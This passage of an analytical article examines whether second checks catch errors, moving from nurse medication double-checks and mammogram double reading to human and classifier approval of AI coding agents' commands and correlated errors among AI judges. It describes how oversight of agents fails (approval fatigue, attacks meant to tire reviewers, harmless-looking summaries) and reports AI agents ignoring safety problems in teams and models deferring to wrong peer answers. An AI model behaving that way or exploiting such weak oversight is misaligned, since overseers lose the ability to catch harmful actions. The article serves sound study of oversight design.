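The policy let nurses decide whether to get a second check on the other 1,577 doses, most of which were lower-risk drugs such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. They asked for one on 416 doses. The observers found 29 errors per 100 checked doses and 37 per 100 unchecked doses. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). Only seven of the checks were independent, and the rest were open. Open checks were therefore associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to make them, but not when the policy required them.

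One possible reason is that nurses who ask for an optional check are usually unsure about something. The colleague then has a real question to answer, and may look harder than at one of many routine requests. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. If nurses asked mostly about difficult doses, the real benefit may be larger than the measured one.

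But the figures could also exaggerate the benefit. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to prepare the dose properly. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and experience, but they couldn't adjust for every difference in how careful the nurses were or how busy their shifts were.

Each required check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Together, the checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

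### A trial of independent checks

Because the Sydney nurses so rarely checked independently, the first study couldn't show whether independent checks work. Westbrook and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs on a simulated ward, with one two-hour session per pair. Every pair used both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. The nurses handled 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error that the researchers had planted.

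Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks. After statistical adjustment, double checks caught 11% more errors (confidence interval 1% to 21%). The table compares these rates with what two independent nurses would catch.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Two independent nurses at the solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
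| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the second nurse added about half of what an independent and equally careful colleague would have. The pairs caught about as much as 1.4 independent nurses. Pairs in the 2016 chemical plant experiment also seem to have lost about half of the possible gain.

In the trial, pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses, even though each nurse became less vigilant when working in a pair. Westbrook's article describes the trial as showing that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. The 10% refers to each nurse's own performance, not the pair's. The researchers measured this social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker in a pair.

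The first nurse's loafing explains only a small part of the shortfall. If the first nurse had caught about 60% of the errors instead of 66%, and the second had caught errors at the normal solo rate, the pair would have caught about 86%. Pairs actually caught 78%, so the second nurse must have found less than half of the errors the first one missed. The second nurse may have loafed more than the first, or the errors that got past the first nurse may have been hard for anyone to notice.

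### Why did only experienced nurses benefit?

Experienced nurses gained almost as much from a partner as two independent checkers would, while early-career nurses gained nothing measurable. Early-career nurses scored lower in pairs, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that double checks made them worse. The difference between the two groups is probably real. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time if experience made no difference.

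Early-career nurses were the better checkers when they worked alone. But they detected 26% more errors alone than as the first checker in a pair, which implies that they caught only about 58% as first checkers. The second nurse then caught roughly a fifth of the remaining errors.

Perhaps the early-career nurses assumed that a colleague would know better and tried less hard, like the weaker members in Kerr and Bruun's experiments. But the less experienced nurses were the better checkers here, and probably didn't know it. A company that pairs a new engineer with a senior one could therefore lose some of the new engineer's attention without getting much more from the senior one.

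A simulation probably makes second checks look more useful than they are on a ward. The researchers planted more than one error for every two doses, so the nurses had good reason to keep looking, and the nurses knew they were in a study. Double checks also added about five minutes to each set of drugs. According to Westbrook, nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward.

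The trial also doesn't show that independence made the difference, because it had no group doing open checks. Laboratory studies, too, provide better evidence that blind checks keep the second person working than that they catch many more errors.

### A dispute over older studies

An earlier randomised trial found a larger effect. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Among pairs who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong vial, compared with 9% and 54% of pairs who needed only a single check.

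These gains are suspiciously large. If one check catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent checks should catch about 17%, not 33%. For the wrong vial, they should catch 79%, not 100%. The double-checking pairs were giving insulin, while the others were giving a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin. The counts were also small, since the 33% represents seven pairs and the 9% represents two.

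In some of the sessions, an inexperienced nurse suspected an error and a more experienced colleague talked them out of acting on it. The calculations for independent reviewers don't account for this. Under joint approval, an objection stops an action only if the person who raised it doesn't back down.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double checks. They counted another, the Douglass trial, as showing no significant association. The third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to say that double checks reduce errors.

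ISMP disagreed, arguing in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019) that all seven studies comparing single and double checks had found fewer errors with double checks. That seems inconsistent with one of the seven, which covered 12 rural US hospitals. According to Koyama and colleagues, 9 of 10 errors in that study reached patients under double checking, compared with 16 of 23 under single checking. These numbers are too small to show that double checks did worse, but they don't show a benefit either.

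In the largest trial in the review, three wards of an Australian geriatric unit gave 129,234 doses, switching between single and double checks. They recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The relative reduction is 29%, but at these rates it takes more than 1,100 double checks to prevent one error.

The Australian researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors. The observers in Sydney found more than a hundred times as many errors per dose, partly because they counted more kinds of mistake. Nobody knows whether double checks prevent the same share of unrecorded errors as of recorded ones. If they do, they prevent far more errors than the trial suggests.

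### When does ISMP recommend a second check?

ISMP and Westbrook agree more than their articles suggest, since both think nurses do too many checks to do them well. ISMP opposes double-checking every high-risk drug or every child's medicine, and wants hospitals to save independent checks for a few especially dangerous steps. Candidates include opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy given into a vein. Westbrook wants nurses to decide for themselves when a drug needs a second check.

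ISMP is too optimistic about how well the remaining checks will work. It says that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from studies of pharmacy work, where checking is a large part of the job. Other studies in ISMP's table found much lower rates. In one, a second nurse with a checklist caught only 15% of cases in which the drug was for the wrong patient. The rate rose to 80% when the checklist specifically told the nurse to verify the patient's identity, so telling the second nurse what to look for helped more than just having one.

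ISMP also says that a second person is likely to miss errors whose cause affects both checkers, called common-mode failures. A colleague who repeats a nurse's dose calculation will rarely make the same mistake, but a misleading label can confuse both of them even if they check independently.

### A hospital that stopped requiring double checks

Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed a 24-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States as it replaced independent double checks with single checks. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021), the team changed its approach after reading research on why nurses found independent checks hard to follow and benefit from.

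Konwinski and colleagues reviewed 37,968 doses of high-risk drugs given to 4,417 children over 40 months. They found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay when single checks replaced double checks. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.9. The share of nurses who supported single checking rose from 59% to 94%.

This result is reassuring, but the unit could easily have missed a rise in errors. Nurses can report only the errors that somebody notices. Without a second nurse, there is one fewer person to notice them, so reports could stay level while errors rise. Deaths are counted more reliably, but they would reveal few of these errors, since Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 4% cause harm. The unit also compared two periods, so other changes over the 40 months could have affected the results.

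Double checks are also meant to make theft harder, which studies of errors don't measure. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) collected policies from 82 English hospital trusts, and all of them required double checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. With a double check, a nurse who wants to steal morphine has to deceive or recruit a colleague. An open check may be good enough for this, provided the second nurse watches where the drug goes.

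The English policies are less convincing as a protection against mistakes. Although 63% required the check to be independent, only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and 4% said that practice always followed the policy.

Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) want to find out whether hospitals can safely do less checking. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, they plan to make single checks the default in six hospital services across three NHS trusts. New and temporary staff will prepare and check a drug by themselves, but can ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This option resembles the voluntary checks that were associated with fewer errors in Sydney. The study has no comparison group because it is meant to prepare for a randomised trial.

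Second checks among doctors did better in at least one randomised trial. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises a trial in which pairs of emergency doctors checked each other's work. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because of fewer near misses. The trial is therefore better evidence that cross-checking catches mistakes than that it prevents serious injuries.

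### Two radiologists, or one with software

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* explains that if either radiologist thinks a scan looks suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

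Having two radiologists read each scan is close to joint approval, since a scan passes as normal only if both agree. But if they disagree, a consensus meeting can overrule the objection, like the slower stage of Anthropic's classifier. The meeting reduces false alarms, at the risk of dismissing a cancer that one radiologist spotted.

According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan.

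*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each scan. One radiologist read each scan rated low or intermediate risk, and two read each scan rated high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

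*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist. The average scan therefore had about 1.1 human readers instead of two, which fits the trial's reported 44% cut in reading workload.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, even though the AI group had far fewer human readings. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

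These catch rates are uncertain because nobody knows how many cancers there really were. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble. Screening with AI clearly found more cancers, but the evidence that it missed fewer dangerous ones is weaker.

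The trial doesn't show that one radiologist is as good as two, because no scan in the AI group was read by one radiologist without software. It compared pairs of radiologists with a combination of radiologists and software, which have different strengths. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this software correctly flags about half of interval cancers, the ones that screening missed. A third radiologist with the same training as the first two might well miss more of them.

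The software also decided which scans needed a second radiologist. In standard double reading, the second radiologist spends as much time on an obviously normal scan as on a doubtful one. The trial simultaneously changed the number of readers, the help they received and the choice of scans for double reading, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

The trial also didn't measure how carefully each radiologist looked. Radiologists may have paid less attention when the software rated a scan as low risk, like the people who searched circuit boards after a robot had. If so, the software's benefit outweighed the loss from their reduced attention.

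### Asking a team or naming a programmer

Programmers usually ask a colleague to read a change before it becomes part of the shared code. At Meta, a programmer could send the request to one person or to a whole team. Any team member could respond to a team request, so each member could also leave it to someone else.

Meta's researchers suspected that assigning a code review only to a team, rather than to a named person, was slowing down reviews. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby et al., 2023) describes a randomised experiment that tested this in spring 2023 with about 12,500 programmers. When a programmer had assigned only a team, the system could also name one recommended person as the reviewer. Naming someone greatly reduced the time that changes waited for review.

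This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility in ordinary office work, with real delays and no experimenter to perform for. It also fits the volunteer's dilemma.

But the experiment measured speed, not the number of bugs that reviewers caught. A named reviewer may read more carefully because the job is clearly theirs, or may hurry because the author is waiting for them in particular. At an approval gate, an unanswered request only delays the AI agent's action, which is annoying but usually safe. Hurried review is a bigger risk because a reviewer who approves the request without reading it could let a harmful action run.

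The experiment also compared a team to one named person, so it didn't test one named person against two. If a company requires two named reviewers to both approve a change, neither can leave the reply to the other, but each can still leave the careful reading to the other.

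## How carefully do people review the actions of AI agents?

Many programmers now review an AI agent's commands as well as its finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The agent shows the user the command and waits for approval or refusal. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks for approval in cases such as when it needs to act outside a restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

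An approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Both the user and any second reviewer would have to open the file to find out what they were approving. The paper also analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval and so never saw the request, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information.

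### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But a high approval rate alone doesn't prove this. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex can't get bored, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that they read the plans. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

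Users' settings are better evidence that people don't value the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Nearly all of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

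*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve the same kind of action out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust it.

Some users seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. This can work well when a task goes wrong slowly, but it is much less useful against a single irreversible command, which may finish before anyone can stop it.

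### One dangerous command among the prompts

To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

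Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. The testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts without getting tired. A break would help a tired reviewer but not one who has concluded that the prompts never matter.

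Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In its model, reviewers tire with each request, and the safest policy sends them only some of the actions. The paper simulates fatigue rather than studying real reviewers, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with its result.

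An attacker could also tire or mislead a reviewer on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

### What would a second reviewer have added?

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

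| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the tester both had to approve each command, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, but 76 points more than the tester alone.

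Adding a person to the classifier helps little, partly because people caught so few dangerous commands and partly because they missed many of the same ones as the classifier. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. If each command were a separate test, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of different commands, and the evidence of overlap is weaker if many testers saw the same few.

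The overlap between the two reviewers' misses removes about 60% of the small gain from adding a person whose misses were independent of the classifier's. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.09, but with reviewers this unequal it could not be higher than about 0.14, even if people caught nothing that the classifier missed.

A human veto could also cause many extra refusals. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and that people refuse 3% of the harmless ones, the rate at which users reject prompts in general. The veto would stop about 0.06 more harmful actions and refuse up to 30 more harmless ones. That is up to roughly 500 extra refusals for each extra harmful action stopped, compared with 22 in the earlier example of two reviewers who each catch 70%.

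Letting the person overrule the classifier would be far worse than giving them a veto. With an overrule, an action would stop only if both objected, and the catch rate would fall to 137 of 1,053, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a command if they knew the classifier had blocked it, but the testers had no such warning, so we can't tell from the study how much harder. This matters because Claude Code sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

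Anthropic didn't test two people together. Two testers who reviewed each command independently, without becoming less careful, would have caught about 25%. Matching the classifier would take about 15 such people, each with a veto. A majority vote would catch less than one person alone, since three people who each catch 13.6% would together catch only 5%.

Adding reviewers also doesn't solve the problem of long sessions if they all see every prompt. Three independent reviewers who each catch 5% would together catch about 14%, which is still less than the 17% that one person caught early in a session.

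### Would people protect their own projects better?

Anthropic makes the classifier and sells the product that uses it, so the company has an interest in this result. The gap is large enough to make the result hard to dismiss, but the study didn't compare how often people and the classifier block harmless commands. Anthropic's earlier test of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents found false blocks in 0.4% of cases, but no people reviewed the same actions.

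The main limitation is that the testers worked on someone else's project. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong files, and they might not have known which files mattered. A programmer working on their own project has a reason to stop such a command and the knowledge to recognise it.

Owners may also have information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows whether they meant that, so an attentive owner might catch many more of the classifier's misses than the testers'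 5%.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the classifier, but less strongly than the tester study does, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

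Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if they do so in addition to the classifier, because such changes are rare enough for a person to read each one properly. But the company has published no data on how many dangerous commands people catch under those conditions.

### People who catch more

People did much better in an experiment with simpler requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1%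 of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

They may have caught so much more than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. But some of the overreach was mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome it. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

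Yan also tested whether people reject more when a model filters the requests first. The model approved 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to people. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so seeing fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably stricter. Perhaps even the full 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Even counting what their "never" rules blocked, they stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, much like the overcompensation Sagan feared among nuclear guards, but the experiment can't confirm this.

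Yan didn't test pairs either, but the results for each action allow a rough estimate. If two people had each decided independently at the same rates, and one refusal had been enough to block an action, they would have blocked about 80% of the overreach instead of 60%. They would also have refused up to 11% of the required actions instead of 6%. Both people would have missed some of the same overreach, because nearly everyone approved the call to the airport.

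Finding a mistake in an agent's finished code is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

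People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so the difference in time spent looking would be smaller. More skilled programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

A visible failure made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after the agent had produced code that failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. With so few cases, the size of this effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that a single obvious mistake by an agent won't keep its reviewers careful for long.

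Feedback and money can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people who solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Combining immediate feedback with a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Approvers rarely get such feedback, since a bad approval may cause no visible damage for weeks.

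People sometimes check AI well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They generally did better than either the assistant alone or people working without it.

### Do groups resist wrong AI advice better?

None of these studies had several people decide together. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI gives a group a recommendation. As with the crews in the flight simulator, the question is whether a second person helps when the machine is wrong.

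In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a program that some US courts have used. The study compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups of two or three who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

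| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Correct decisions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. At an approval gate, following good advice more often may not make up for following wrong advice that leads to an irreversible action.

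Based on the chat logs, one reason may be that some groups used the AI's prediction as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. One person wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

The groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time, under a rule that required them to agree on an answer. Under joint approval, a disagreement would have stopped the action. If individuals follow wrong advice 53% of the time and their errors are independent, two people would both follow it 28% of the time, and three people 15%. The actual rates under joint approval would be higher because some cases mislead everyone, but requiring the groups to agree removed much of the protection that comes from having several people.

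A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that got 6 of them wrong. Groups of four were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They also solved 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals with the same AI.

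This is weak evidence because there were only a handful of groups. Natali and colleagues report six, though their statistics imply seven. For some groups, they also measured the change from the average of the members' first answers instead of from an answer the group had agreed on.

Still, two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The students each wrote down an answer before seeing the AI's, while Chiang's participants saw the prediction from the start. The students' puzzles also had answers that one person could prove to the others, but Chiang's participants couldn't prove that a defendant wouldn't reoffend. Reviewing a command can be like either task. An engineer can prove that a pod belongs to another team by looking it up, but may not be able to prove that the user's vague request didn't authorise deleting it.

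So it isn't clear whether groups rely more on wrong AI advice than individuals do. The larger experiment found that they do, at least when members see the advice first and have to reach a consensus. A much larger field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. It found that individuals with AI developed products as well as pairs without it, but it didn't measure whether people noticed bad advice.

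Another approach is for a person and an AI to decide independently, with a second person settling disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that this leads to more accurate decisions than having one person take the AI's advice. But it amounts to majority approval, so it could be a poor choice for dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, nearly all the disagreements were over commands that the classifier blocked and the tester approved. If a second tester, no more careful than the first, had settled them, the catch rate would have fallen from 89% to about 23%. A tiebreaker who knows about the dispute may well read more carefully, but they would have to be right about most of the disputes to match the classifier alone.

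## Do several AI reviewers count as several opinions?

AI reviews are quick and cheap, so an approval gate could ask nine models about every command. If the first model blocks 89% of dangerous commands, how close the panel comes to blocking all of them depends on how often the other eight miss the same commands as the first.

### Tired reviewers and reviewers with colleagues

AI reviewers don't tire as people do, which fits the steady catch rate of Anthropic's classifier over long sessions. Using a model doesn't change it, so if each review starts from a fresh prompt, the model treats the five-hundredth request the same way as the first.

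A developer can also keep a model from reviewing less carefully because there are other reviewers, by leaving them out of its prompt. An engineer will usually find out that there is a second approver.

AI agents that have information about their teammates can behave more like people. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching sepsis and a limit on spending, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the programs written by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. With two less capable models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

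Diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem outside their own part. Requiring a reviewer to approve each part did not reliably help, even when the reviewer was told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

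These agents were building software together, and a model that reviews a single command has less reason to leave the danger for others to handle. Still, the experiment shows that diffusion of responsibility can occur in AI systems.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested a setup closer to an open second check. They gave models a problem along with a wrong answer that other AI models supposedly supported. When two invented models backed the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, fell from 100% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer.

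Shehata and Li call this loafing, but some of it looks more like deference. In one test, the model's written reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but its final answer was right only 23% of the time. A reviewer like this might work out that a command is dangerous and approve it anyway because the others did. The invented colleagues were always wrong, so the experiment can't show how often following real colleagues would help. Still, the results are a good reason to have AI reviewers work without seeing each other's judgments, which is easy to arrange when the developer controls what each model sees.

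### Nine models, about two votes

Models that never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes, because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three of the four tests were about language inference. In two of them, a model read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, it chose the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question in these three tests, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth test, the model chose the better of two AI responses.

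| Test | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Prediction for independent errors | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Better AI response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the language tests, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the models' errors had been independent. The best single model matched the panel on the first test and beat it on the others.

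However, a company wouldn't know in advance which model was best. Qwen3-32B did best on the first set of sentence pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the second. A company that chose Claude for its results on the second set would have got 68.3% on the first, less than the panel got. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first set, so voting did better, on average, than picking a model at random.

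### Where does the effective number come from?

The effective number of reviewers comes from a formula in survey statistics. Each wrong vote counts as 1 and each right vote as 0. If every reviewer is wrong with probability *m*, each vote has variance *v* = *m*(1 − *m*), which measures how much the vote varies from one request to the next.

The variance of the total of *n* votes is the sum of their separate variances, *nv*, plus a term for each ordered pair of reviewers. There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. If *r* is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, each pair adds *rv* on average. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average vote:

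*v* · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *k* independent votes has variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would be equally noisy:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*k* equals *n* when the reviewers' errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. When Kohli's nine models compared AI responses, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two independent reviewers. As the panel grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 here. A hundred models with the same average correlation would count as only 2.2.

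This formula measures the noise in an average, so it suits majority approval better than joint approval, whose reliability depends on how often all the reviewers fail at once.

On the first set of sentence pairs, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If a wrong answer were like missing a harmful action, requiring all nine to approve would have caught 94.9% of harmful actions, compared with 67.5% for an average model. About 2.6 independent models would have done as well. But at least one model was wrong on 71% of the questions, so if a wrong answer were like refusing a harmless request, the same rule would have blocked 71% of harmless requests.

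Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. The nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those shared answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors were independent.

### Would different prompts or developers help?

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the models' responses made almost no difference to the overlap. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it slightly.

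Choosing models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous sentences, where a model's "error" is a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent opinions on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 on the language tests, about twice as many as the models. But people's errors can overlap with a model's too. In Anthropic's study, the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

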